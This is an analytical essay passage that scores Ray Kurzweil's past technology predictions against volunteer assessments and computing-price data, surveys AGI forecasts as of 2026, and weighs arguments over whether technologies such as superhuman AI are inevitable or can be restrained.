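Nobody can check the 2045 prediction yet, but the dates for many of Kurzweil's other predictions have passed. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes the world as he expected it to be in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He presents the results as a public track record for the law of accelerating returns, so their accuracy matters in judging his later predictions.

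### Kurzweil's score for himself

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) grades 147 predictions he had made for 2009. He counts 115 as correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups total 127, or 86%, the figure his admirers usually repeat.

He labels predictions "essentially correct" if he expected them to come true within a year or two. He says he counts them because the book made its predictions by decade and because his critics had never accused him of being a few years out. They had said he was wrong by decades or centuries, or that the thing would never happen. This is a good answer to those who said "never", but it is less useful to someone who wants to know whether to expect an event in 2045 or 2055.

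Counting all twelve late predictions as misses would only lower Kurzweil's score from 86% to 78%. The 86% also excludes his partial successes. For example, he predicted that people would create most text by dictating it to a computer. He concedes that they didn't, but gives himself partial credit because a dictation app had become popular on the iPhone in December 2009.

He also complains that critics pick out his failures. One critic listed five false predictions and three accurate ones, and ignored nearly all the rest. The complaint is fair, and the obvious remedy is for someone else to score the whole list.

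### What volunteers made of the same book

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to score Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reports the ratings of nine volunteers he recruited on the rationality forum LessWrong and on a Reddit forum about the future. He divided the predictions into 172 statements and gave each volunteer the list in a different random order. They could rate a statement as true, weakly true, weakly false or false, or say that they could not decide. One volunteer rated all 172 statements and another rated only ten. The nine volunteers gave 531 ratings in total.

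Of those ratings, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. A separate group on the volunteering website Youtopia was harsher, with 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil could not claim an accuracy above 50%.

Armstrong extended the deadline for Kurzweil's predictions to the end of 2011, because he thought Kurzweil had forced many of them into a ten-year format. But he told the raters to give ambiguous statements no benefit of the doubt. They had to ask what a reader in 1999 would have taken a statement to mean, and whether that reader could have profited from believing it.

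One prediction shows how much the scoring rules affect the result. Kurzweil wrote that manufacturers would commonly embed personal computers in clothing and in jewellery such as rings and earrings. He marks this as correct, citing, among other things, phones in shirt pockets, music players clipped to blouses, computers in hearing aids and a travel jacket with eighteen pockets for gadgets. Under Armstrong's rules, it is hard to rate the prediction better than weakly false, because somebody who believed it in 1999 would have invested in computerised earrings and would not have profited from sales of jackets with gadget pockets.

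The other prediction was that a supercomputer would reach 20 petaflops, or 20 million billion calculations per second, which was Kurzweil's estimate for the human brain at the time. In 2009, IBM's Roadrunner ran at a little over one petaflop. Kurzweil rates the prediction as essentially correct because IBM was already building a 20-petaflop machine that it planned to start up in 2012. Under Armstrong's rules, the prediction is false even with the two extra years. Kurzweil said it was off by a few years, and a critic replied that it was "wildly, laughably wrong". Supercomputers were getting faster so quickly that a machine with a twentieth of the predicted power could be only three years behind the forecast.

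Kurzweil counts both predictions towards his 86%, but Armstrong would count neither as true. Since Kurzweil classed only twelve predictions as late, most of the gap between his total and the volunteers' must come from cases like the jewellery, where they disagree about what the words meant. He also marks his prediction of continuous economic expansion in the decade to 2009 as correct, because he had allowed for "occasional corrections". According to the figures he prints, American output per head was almost 4% lower in 2009 than in 2007.

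IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* objects to a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010. He meant that they would be so small that people would wear them and build them into their surroundings. If a processor inside another object counts, the prediction had largely come true before he made it.

### How much a percentage can show

The volunteers' scores also have problems. The raters knew whose predictions they were judging, and people who volunteer to check a famous futurist's predictions may be more willing than he is to call them false. One reader suggested giving some raters the opposite of each prediction, so that "will be common" becomes "will not be common", and checking whether the approval rates for the two versions add up to more than 100%. This control would have helped, but neither Armstrong's group nor Kurzweil did anything like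 it.

The percentage also depends on how finely the scorer divides the text into predictions. In an earlier tally, Kurzweil counted 108 predictions for 2009 and found 102 of them (94%) correct or essentially correct. He later counted 147 in the same book, and Armstrong counted 172. Splitting a prediction can raise or lower the score. Kurzweil predicted that cars would use intelligent roads for long journeys, and added that most local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong's list treats these as two statements. The intelligent roads do not exist, but a rater who marks that statement false and the safer one true gives Kurzweil 50% on the pair.

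Nobody knows what score would count as good, either, and a cautious forecaster can easily get a high one. Luu (2022), in *Futurist predictions*, gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, mainly for making conservative predictions and betting against other people's rash ones, and gives Kurzweil 7%. Kurzweil's claims were much riskier, and most possible outcomes would have made them false. Armstrong therefore thought that even 30% was well above chance, although he had no way to calculate the chance rate. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) comes to much the same view, finding Kurzweil's predictions surprisingly good and his assessment of them very inaccurate.

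That seems to me about right for 2009. His record for 2019 is worse.

### The predictions for 2019

Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 34 volunteers, who gave 3,078 ratings of 105 statements. Armstrong (2020), in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, asked the raters to ignore how trivial a statement was and any effects of the Covid pandemic. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* lists the results, which are shown here beside the totals for 2009.

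| Rating | 2009, nine volunteers | 2019, 34 volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| True or weakly true | 42% | 24% |
| Could not decide | About 12% | 10% |
| False or weakly false | 46% | 67% |

More than half of the 2019 ratings were plain "false". The raters were unanimous about five statements, all rated false and all about virtual reality or touch at a distance. Kurzweil had expected phone calls to include three-dimensional images so convincing that a caller might seem to be in the room, and widely available, fully realistic simulated touch. The statements the raters found most accurate were that a human underclass would still exist and that privacy would remain a political issue despite nearly unbreakable encryption.

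Some of Kurzweil's defenders say that he is right about what will happen but too early about when. If everything arrives ten years later than he says, the singularity moves from 2045 to 2055. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, the forty years between his 2005 book and the singularity become eighty, and the date moves to 2085. His score fell between 2009 and 2019, which fits a doubling slightly better than a constant delay, because a constant delay should matter less over twenty years than over ten. But this is weak evidence, because different people rated different statements in the two studies. Armstrong suggested scoring the 2019 predictions again in 2029 and 2039, which would help to show whether the delay is constant or grows with time.

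A reader of Armstrong's results observed in 2020 that Kurzweil tended to overestimate changes in hardware and biology and did much better on software. Speech recognition and live translation had arrived, though late, while there was no sign of the computers made from carbon nanotubes. This pattern bears directly on his 2045 date for the singularity, which he calculated from hardware.

### The price of computing since 2005

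In his 2005 book, Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by around 2020, counting specialised chips and idle computers on the internet. Whether it did depends on what counts as a calculation. A computer can store each number in 32 bits (binary digits), the usual precision for graphics, or in as few as four, which is much faster and often good enough for running a trained neural network. Kurzweil's unit has no set precision. Using four bits is more generous to his forecast, and he could reasonably argue that a single connection in the brain is no more precise than that.

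Kurzweil predicted that a $1,000 computer would perform about a trillion calculations per second by 2009. In 2010 he showed that it could, citing a graphics card that cost about $500 and had a peak speed of 0.9 trillion calculations per second. The rest of the machine cost another $500. The table applies his method to two later Nvidia cards that also sold for around $500, using the manufacturer's peak speeds. The "predicted" column comes from the formula in his 2001 essay.

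| Year | Predicted | Measured at 32 bits | Measured at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 6 × 10¹¹ | 9 × 10¹¹ (GTX 280) | Not available |
| 2020 | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹³ (RTX 3070) | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 2025 | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10¹³ (RTX 5070) | 5 × 10¹⁴ |

In 2009, progress was slightly ahead of Kurzweil's curve, and he could fairly say that the trend had survived a recession. It then fell behind. He had predicted 10¹⁶ for around 2020, but the 2020 card was short by a factor of about 500 at 32 bits and about 30 at four bits. Five years later, the better of the two figures was still short by a factor of 20. The comparison leaves out idle computers, which would narrow the gap by an amount that is hard to estimate.

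Between 2009 and 2020, the 32-bit figure doubled about every two and a half years. In 2022, Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on computing and AI, found the same rate for 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. Kurzweil's forecast assumed that the doubling time was about a year and would keep shrinking.

Going from 5 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second in 2025 to the 10²⁶ he expected by the mid-2040s takes between 37 and 38 doublings. To fit them in by 2045, the price of computing would have to halve about every six and a half months. At one doubling every two and a half years, they would take until about 2119. Higher spending could help only a little, since spending ten times as much on computers replaces just over three doublings.

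A new kind of hardware could make computing prices fall at the old pace again, as transistors did when vacuum tubes reached their limits. But anyone who uses Kurzweil's curve to defend the 2045 date has to explain why prices will start falling four or five times as fast as they have since 2009.

### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

Kurzweil's prediction that a machine will pass the Turing test by the end of 2029 has done better. In 2002, he and Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, staked $20,000 on it through the Long Now Foundation, with Kapor betting against it. The money and interest will go to a charity of the winner's choice.

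Under the rules the two men negotiated, three judges each hold separate two-hour typed interviews with the computer and three people. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and it must also place level with or above at least two of the people in the judges' rankings.

Machines have already succeeded in experiments with easier rules. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, asked people to chat by text with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, and then to say which was which. Participants judged the language model GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time when the researchers had instructed it to play a particular kind of person, and 36% of the time without that instruction.

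The result does not settle the bet, because five minutes with an untrained judge is a much easier test than two hours with one who knows what to look for. In the same experiment, nearly a quarter of the participants took ELIZA, a very simple program from the 1960s, for a person, so a short chat can evidently mislead a judge for reasons that have little to do with the machine's intelligence. Still, the result makes it very hard to defend the view that machines are centuries away from holding such a conversation.

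Kurzweil has already said how he would respond to losing the bet. In a film he made about his ideas, an artificial character called Ramona fails the test in 2029, so Kapor wins, and then passes it in 2033. Kurzweil accepts that Kapor would deserve the money in that case, but argues that his own view would still be "essentially correct", because Kapor was implying that Kurzweil was wrong by centuries.

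This is a persuasive account of which of them understood AI better. However, the terms of the bet commit Kapor only to the claim that it will not happen by 2029. He could have believed that and still expected it in 2035 rather than centuries later.

### Forecasts within the forecaster's lifetime

Critics often suspect that people who predict the singularity choose a date they hope to live to see. In the early 1990s, Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, noticed that several of her colleagues expected copying a mind into a computer to become possible at about the time they turned seventy. The journalist Joel Garreau made a similar observation, and in 2007 Kevin Kelly named the pattern the Maes-Garreau law. It holds that forecasters tend to date favourable predictions just before the end of their own expected lifespan.

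The better-known dates only partly fit the idea that forecasters choose dates near the end of their own expected lifetimes. Henry Adams would have been 83 in 1921, the year he supposed thought might reach its limit. Good would have been 84 by the end of 2000, and Vinge 86 in 2030. Those ages are suspiciously close, but Kurzweil will be 97 in 2045, and Moravec would be 102 in 2050. Kurzweil may be an exception, since he has co-written two books on how to live long enough to benefit from future medicine and presumably expects to be alive then. A few famous forecasts cannot settle the question, because writers remember some forecasts and forget others.

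In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala tested the claim that forecasters tend to predict human-level AI will arrive shortly before their own expected deaths. They separated 95 predictions of its arrival date from other kinds of statement about AI, such as claims about what would follow if somebody built it, and compared each date with the forecaster's life expectancy. The dates did not cluster shortly before the forecasters' expected deaths.

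More than a third of the predictions Armstrong and Sotala examined placed AI 15 to 25 years after the forecast, regardless of when it was made. A date that far off is close enough for people to care about, but distant enough that the forecaster will probably have moved on before anyone checks. They also found that experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts, and that current predictions were much like the ones that had already failed.

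Good's 1962 forecast of 1978 belongs to this group. Kurzweil's 2045 falls outside it because he published the date forty years ahead. He has also kept the date, while a forecaster who always says "twenty years" has to keep moving it. In 2026, however, 2045 is nineteen years away, so anyone who adopts it now is making the kind of forecast that Armstrong and Sotala learned to distrust.

Because the Maes-Garreau law failed its test, critics cannot dismiss a predicted date just by working out how old the forecaster will be. Hope may still influence these forecasts, since someone who badly wants the singularity might assume a generous growth rate without ever thinking about their own age.

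### Where forecasts stood in 2026

Most current forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, but each forecaster defines it differently. The website Metaculus combines its users' predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute questions a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people who have done unusually well in forecasting competitions. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023.

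| Forecaster and date | What has to happen | Middle forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a Turing test, does well on tests of language and school mathematics, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a two-hour Turing test, assembles a complicated model car, and does well on expert-level questions and programming problems | October 2032 |
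| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 |

The institute's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the panel put the chance of that at 80%. Under that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 50%, so the panel in effect put the overall chance at roughly 40%.

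AI Impacts got the dates 2047 and 2116 from the same survey, the first by asking researchers about machines that could do every task and the second by asking about every occupation. An occupation is made of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, yet the answers are 69 years apart. The researchers may have pictured quite different things when they read the two questions. Whatever the reason, a change of wording can move a forecast of "human-level AI" by decades, so readers can learn very little from a date without knowing how the term was defined.

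Some forecasters expect much faster progress. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI outperforms the best human programmers in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. The group presented the scenario as one plausible future and has revised its estimates several times since.

None of these is a forecast of Kurzweil's billionfold threshold for 2045. The superforecasters' date of 2047 is near his only by coincidence, since their question is much closer to his prediction of human-level AI by 2029. On that reading, their date is eighteen years later than his. The date from Metaculus users is only a few years later than his.

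When Kurzweil first gave the date of 2029, many AI researchers thought it absurd, and in 2010 even Chalmers doubted it. Between AI Impacts' surveys of 2022 and 2023, the median forecast for machines that could do every task moved thirteen years earlier, mostly because language models had done things that researchers had not expected so soon. Over the past decade, people who were confident that AI would progress slowly have been less accurate than Kurzweil.

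A prediction can come true for reasons unrelated to the argument behind it. Kurzweil wrote in 1999 that most teaching and most business meetings would take place at a distance by 2019. This was false in 2019, but it was true in much of the world for part of 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, his defenders will have a much stronger case, since he did expect more computing power to lead to better AI. But the price of computing has fallen far more slowly than his law of accelerating returns requires, and developers have made up the difference with more money and better algorithms. Human-level AI in 2029 would therefore be a reason to take his judgement about AI seriously, but it would not make the curve from which he calculated 2045 any more accurate.

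## What it means to call a technology inevitable

Kurzweil's defenders can admit that his dates tend to be too early and still insist that the singularity is coming. A mistake about the year matters less if nobody can change the outcome. But "inevitable" can refer to at least four different claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

### Four claims

Astronomers expect a solar eclipse to cross the United States on 12 August 2045, and nothing people decide before then will prevent it. The eclipse is inevitable because it follows from laws of nature. Showing that the singularity is inevitable in the same sense would require a law of technological change that holds whatever people decide. A long record of past growth is not enough, for the reason Popper gave about trends.

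Some people who call a technology inevitable mean that someone will eventually build it if it is physically possible. To support this claim, they need evidence that it is possible and a reason to think that people will keep trying until they succeed.

Others mean that the technology will be developed unless people coordinate to stop it. For example, fishing fleets in open waters will take too many fish unless their owners agree on quotas. Overfishing is what happens by default, though governments have prevented it in some places.

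Sometimes "inevitable" means very likely. A forecast of 95% leaves a 5% chance that the event never happens, and much of that chance may depend on what people choose.

| What "inevitable" means | Evidence it needs | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It follows from a law of nature | A law that holds whatever people decide | One clear exception to the law |
| It will happen if it is physically possible | Grounds for thinking it possible and for expecting people to keep trying | A possible technology that nobody ever develops |
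| It will happen unless people coordinate to stop it | Strong incentives for several groups able to build it | Groups that could profit from it but hold back without an agreement |
| It is very likely | A stated probability and a good forecasting record | Repeated misses at the same odds |

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns belongs in the first row. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise + Peril*, also calls nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms, "simply the inevitable result" of a trend towards miniaturisation. But he also argues there that companies and nations would commit economic suicide by giving up new technology. This argument is about incentives, so it supports only the claim that technology advances unless people agree to stop it.

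Vinge's statements are just as mixed. "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will" is a claim about what is possible, his argument for it is about competition, and his window of 2005 to 2030 is a forecast of what is likely. He also compares the singularity to an avalanche, which small things can trigger. He considers the event unavoidable, but writes that the people who start it have some freedom to set the initial conditions and make the result less hostile.

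The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the claim about possibility more carefully than either of them. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), he expects people to obtain every important capability that technology could give them, if research continues. He adds that one can accept this without believing that history had to take the course it did. If history ran again, the Industrial Revolution might come at another time or place, or not at all.

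### The argument from competition

With its assumptions written out, Vinge's 1993 argument runs:

1. Every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage.
2. Several competitors are able to make each advance.
3. A law or custom against it restrains only the people who obey.
4. A group that holds back therefore lets another group get there first, so each group goes ahead.
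5. If superhuman intelligence is possible, somebody will build it.

Vinge thought this would hold even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it. He applied the same reasoning to safety, arguing that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable, so competitors would prefer machines without them.

The argument depends heavily on how many groups can build the technology. Suppose there are a hundred, and each has a 99% chance of holding back in any given decade. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them hold back for a decade is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Over a century it falls below one in 20,000. With only three groups, the chance is 97% for a decade and 74% for a century. A technology that anyone can build in a garage is therefore much harder to stop than one that needs rare equipment. In 2026, only one company, ASML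 in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the most advanced computer chips.

The groups may not decide independently, either. A treaty with inspections makes each country's restraint depend on everyone else's, so the multiplication no longer applies. Vinge explains why a ban in one country would fail, but not why an agreement among all countries would. His argument is good support for the claim that superhuman machines will come unless people coordinate, but not for his stronger claim that governments could not stop their development.

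Vinge's argument is also in tension with his own forecast, which includes human extinction among the possible results. A government that expected everyone to die would have no reason to win the race. The argument works better if the danger is uncertain, because the competitors who worry least will keep going and the others may follow for fear of losing.

### Inventions made more than once

If one inventor had died young, somebody else would often have made the same invention. (Roughly) Daily (2025) quotes the writer Brian Potter on the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell filed a patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours before his competitor Elisha Gray. Kevin Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable* cites a history of the electric light that lists 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison.

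The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas collected 148 such cases. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any one inventor. The argument has three steps:

1. Several people often make the same invention independently at about the same time.
2. The best explanation is that existing knowledge and tools had made the invention ready to be found.
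3. So once the conditions exist, somebody will find it.

Researchers disagree about how often separate teams invent the same thing at nearly the same time. Mark Lemley, a law professor, claims in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that almost every significant new technology was invented by two or more teams at nearly the same time. John Howells and Ron Katznelson reply, in IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley’s “The Myth of the Sole Inventor”* (2011), that he has the facts wrong about Edison, the Wright brothers, James Watt's steam engine and penicillin. Clancy objects in *How common is independent discovery?* that a list of examples shows that independent discovery is possible but not how often it happens, because nobody compiled the list from a full survey of ideas. He finds that independent discovery is more common among big ideas than among others.

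In 1963, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared discovery to a thousand blindfolded men each reaching at random for one of a thousand apples on a tree. About 368 apples are reached by one man, 264 by two or more, and 368 by nobody. Multiple discovery can therefore be very common even when more than a third of the available discoveries go unmade. After five such rounds, with a thousand men reaching each time, only about seven apples remain. The model supports the idea that people who keep searching will find nearly everything, but it doesn't predict when they will make any particular discovery, and it assumes that nobody decides against pursuing one.

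Bell and Gray also lived in the same country, read the same science and hoped to sell to the same customers. Their case shows that the invention of the telephone did not depend on Bell, but not that a society with different laws or markets would have produced it in 1876. Robert Merton, the sociologist who did most to develop the subject, wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. That attention depends partly on what a society funds and permits.

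Kelly accepts that proof would require running history again. As the nearest substitute, he uses ancient societies on different continents, which developed technologies in a similar order despite having little or no contact. This is better evidence than two Americans seeking patents on the same invention, and farming and writing did appear independently in the Old World and the Americas. The wheel fits the pattern less well. People in ancient Mexico had the idea, since they made small figurines with working wheels, but they did not use wheeled vehicles, probably because they had no animals to pull them.

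### Joy's proposal and Kurzweil's answer

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* that people should deliberately leave some technologies undeveloped. His article for *Wired* (Joy, 2000) was about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. All three could produce things that copy themselves, so one accident or one malicious person might do unlimited harm. Joy considered defensive shields but thought they would be at least as dangerous as the threat. The only realistic alternative he saw was "relinquishment", by which he meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

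His main precedent was biological weapons. The United States abandoned them unilaterally because they take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so American research would have ended up arming other countries and terrorists. In this case competition was a reason to stop. Treaties followed in 1972 for biological weapons and 1993 for chemical ones.

Joy acknowledged that governments had built the weapons of the twentieth century in their own laboratories, whereas companies were developing the new technologies for profit. He thought inspectors would have to check commercial sites on an unprecedented scale, which would weaken privacy and the protection of trade secrets. Scientists would also need something like a Hippocratic oath and the courage to report colleagues.

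Kurzweil shared Joy's concern about the dangers, and had helped to bring them to his attention. His case against giving up whole fields of research, published that October, has four premises:

1. A field such as nanotechnology is the work of many separate projects with different aims, so there is no single programme to stop.
2. The benefits and dangers come from the same knowledge. Medicine, for example, depends on progress in chemistry, biology and computing.
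3. Anyone who gives up the benefits loses to competitors.
4. A broad ban would drive research underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly on it.

The second premise is the most persuasive, because it explains why a ban on a whole field would make people give up so much that they would be unwilling to keep it. The fourth is weaker than it looks. Kurzweil writes that development would continue underground "unimpeded by ethics or regulation", which may be true, but secret work usually has less money, fewer people and no open market. His calculation of 2045 assumes the world spends $1 trillion a year on computers, which nobody could do in secret.

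He also accepts a limited version of Joy's proposal, which he calls "fine-grained" relinquishment. Engineers would agree never to build machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment, or would make such machines fetch their instructions from a secure central server. So he believes people could choose not to build a particular machine even while the field around it advanced. It is hard to say whether a singularity is more like a particular machine or a whole field. Cheaper computing comes from a very broad field, but a machine that designs its own successors is a particular kind of system, and a ban on it could leave most of computing unaffected.

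Max More, a philosopher who also replied to Joy, accepted that Kurzweil's limited version could reduce the dangers but thought Joy's broader proposal was a fantasy. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, he points out that the world failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though they are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. That failure was only partial. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. In 2026, nine countries have them, and South Africa built several and then dismantled them.

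### Sand in a box

Bostrom's version, which he calls the Technological Completion Conjecture, is that if scientific and technological development does not effectively stop, people will obtain all important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide. This does not depend on rivalry.

He asks the reader to picture all these capabilities as a large box, and research effort as sand pouring into it. Where people pour determines which corners fill first. But if they keep pouring, the whole box fills, because sand slides from the high piles into the gaps. In the same way, better instruments and general knowledge eventually make a neglected technology so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough.

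Falling costs are a serious problem for anyone who wants to stop a technology permanently. If a project costs $1 billion and the cost halves every five years, it will cost about $1 million after fifty years. The people enforcing a ban would at first have to watch only a few governments and large companies, but later every well-funded laboratory.

Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop with any amount of effort. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research in general continues, for example because of a permanent and successful ban. He also allows that someone could find the conjecture plausible as a general rule and look for exceptions.

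He also says that the conjecture does not predict how people will use a capability once they have it, or whether they will use it at all. The results depend on which technologies come first, and on laws, cultures, individual choices and luck. Applied to the singularity, the conjecture would mean that people will one day be able to build superhuman machines, if such machines are possible. It would not mean that they will build very many, merge with them or hand over control.

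### When people held back

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases where somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but did not pursue it, because it would have harmed others. Jeffrey Heninger has investigated three of these cases in detail.

The first concerns nuclear power. According to AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, resistance began with the cancellation of a plant at Bodega Bay, California, in 1964. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Germany decided in 2011 to close its reactors, the last of which shut down in 2023. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* reports that safety rules made new plants in the United States about ten times as expensive. Heninger attributes the resistance to local protests that grew into national movements, and to accidents such as Chernobyl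 and Fukushima. France built many reactors during the same decades, and in 2025 Italy's government approved a draft law to bring nuclear power back. National politics can therefore restrict a technology for a long time without eliminating it worldwide.

Geoengineering is the deliberate cooling of the planet, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that it could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much. No country has tried it on a large scale, because environmental groups and many climate scientists have opposed even small experiments. This restraint depended on a small community and was fragile. Research was close to taboo until a prominent scientist discussed it openly in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold.

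In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts thinks such trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. Ethics boards rarely approve them, partly because a board gets the blame if a volunteer dies but little credit for a vaccine that arrives early. The first COVID-19 challenge trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

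These cases count against Vinge's first premise, since the potential benefits were enormous and the people in charge still held back. But the main reason to doubt this, which AI Impacts itself raises, is that it is unclear who would have received the benefits. Cleaner air from nuclear power helps everyone a little, and a vaccine maker would not have earned much more by finishing a month earlier. Any one company or government may have stood to gain only a hundredth of the total value.

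The nuclear case is also relevant to Bostrom's sand analogy. Reactors were getting cheaper as companies built more of them, until regulation and protest slowed construction from about 1970. With fewer plants to learn from, builders stopped cutting costs, and high costs became another reason not to build. Opponents of geoengineering likewise cite a lack of evidence that it is safe, but the evidence is lacking partly because they oppose experiments. So a restriction can make a technology either easier or harder to pursue over time. The effect is probably weaker when related fields keep producing better tools.

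Supersonic airliners failed for more ordinary reasons. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only British Airways and Air France flew it. It burned a lot of fuel, and people on the ground hated the sonic boom. The US Congress ended funding for a larger American rival in 1971, and regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. It didn't take a world treaty to stop these aircraft, because their advantage over an ordinary jet was too small to justify the cost. In 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban, and at least one American company hopes to sell a new supersonic airliner.

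Human reproductive cloning is probably the best example of a possible technology that nobody has pursued successfully. Scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and a team in Shanghai announced in 2018 that it had cloned monkeys by a similar method. Thirty years after Dolly, no birth of a cloned person has been confirmed. Many countries prohibit human reproductive cloning, though the United States has no federal law against it. Most attempts at cloning animals end in failed pregnancies or sick newborns, few people want a cloned child, and a doctor who tried would risk disgrace. Because demand is so weak, the case can't show what would happen with a technology that offered wealth or military power.

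Restraint has often failed, too. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to develop them, which is consistent with Kurzweil's argument about underground research. Even so, the United States did not resume its own programme when it found out. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos. One willing researcher was enough to break a broad consensus among his colleagues, although he went to prison for it.

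The atomic bomb is the most important failure, and Joy's account of it complicates the argument from competition. American physicists began work because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed that competitor, and some of them suggested stopping. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory, argued for continuing because the new United Nations ought to know about atomic weapons from the start. Joy thinks the project more likely continued because of momentum, since the first test was only weeks away. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but the plan failed amid mutual distrust, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

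### A delay and a date

A determinist can answer that all these cases are only delays. Supersonic flight may return, Italy may build reactors, and somebody may yet clone a person. This answer is valid for a claim with no date, because even five hundred years without a technology would not contradict the statement that it will come eventually. But this also means that no one can ever test the statement by waiting, and it doesn't help a person who wants to know what will happen in their lifetime.

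A claim that a technology is inevitable is harder to defend when it includes a date. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a singularity is 2% in every year from 2027 onwards. The chance that it happens is then about 32% by the end of 2045 and 98% within two hundred years. If governments halt the necessary work for the first twenty years, after which the 2% applies again, the chance within two hundred years only falls to 97%, but the chance by 2045 falls to zero. Somebody who is nearly certain that the singularity will happen one day can therefore seriously doubt that it will happen by 2045, and an opponent can refute the 2045 prediction without showing that the technology will never be developed.

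The best arguments for inevitability also don't establish a date. Competition explains why people hurry but not how much work remains, and Bostrom's box could take a century or ten thousand years to fill. Readiness doesn't determine a date very closely either. (Roughly) Daily quotes Potter on the maser, the forerunner of the laser, whose scientific and technical ingredients existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them. Kurzweil's 2045 date therefore depends on his growth curve as well as these arguments, and on people not slowing that growth. The pauses that AI companies announced in 2026 lasted weeks or months, but even short pauses are decisions that can't be predicted from a growth curve.

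A delay can also change more than the date. Kurzweil hopes to be alive for the singularity, and a forty-year delay could determine whether he is. A society that gets a dangerous technology forty years later may have better or worse defences against it.

### Technological determinism

In Discover's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston describes the claim that nobody can resist AI as the latest version of technological determinism. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society must adapt to it. Few scholars now accept the label, partly because it has covered so many different ideas.

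In 1990, the political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three accounts of technological determinism. On the nomological account, the present state of technology and the laws of nature permit only one future, whatever people think or want. On the normative account, people have come to value efficiency and productivity so highly that they no longer ask whether a technology is good, so technology seems to develop by itself. On the third account, technologies have consequences nobody intended. Bimber argued that only the nomological account is technological determinism, since the normative account is about people's values and unintended consequences can happen without determinism.

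By his standard, the law of accelerating returns is a form of technological determinism if Kurzweil means it literally. Vinge's argument is not, because it depends partly on how people behave. He calls the singularity an inevitable consequence of "humans' natural competitiveness" combined with what technology makes possible. People have often found ways to limit their competitiveness, such as fishing quotas and arms treaties.

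Sally Wyatt, who studies technology and society, added in 2008 that people also use determinism as a justification, as when an employer says that new machines leave no choice but to dismiss staff. She distinguished this from determinism as a description of history, from the research method of starting with the technology and tracing its effects, and from Bimber's normative kind. People can keep using the justification even after scholars have refuted the description.

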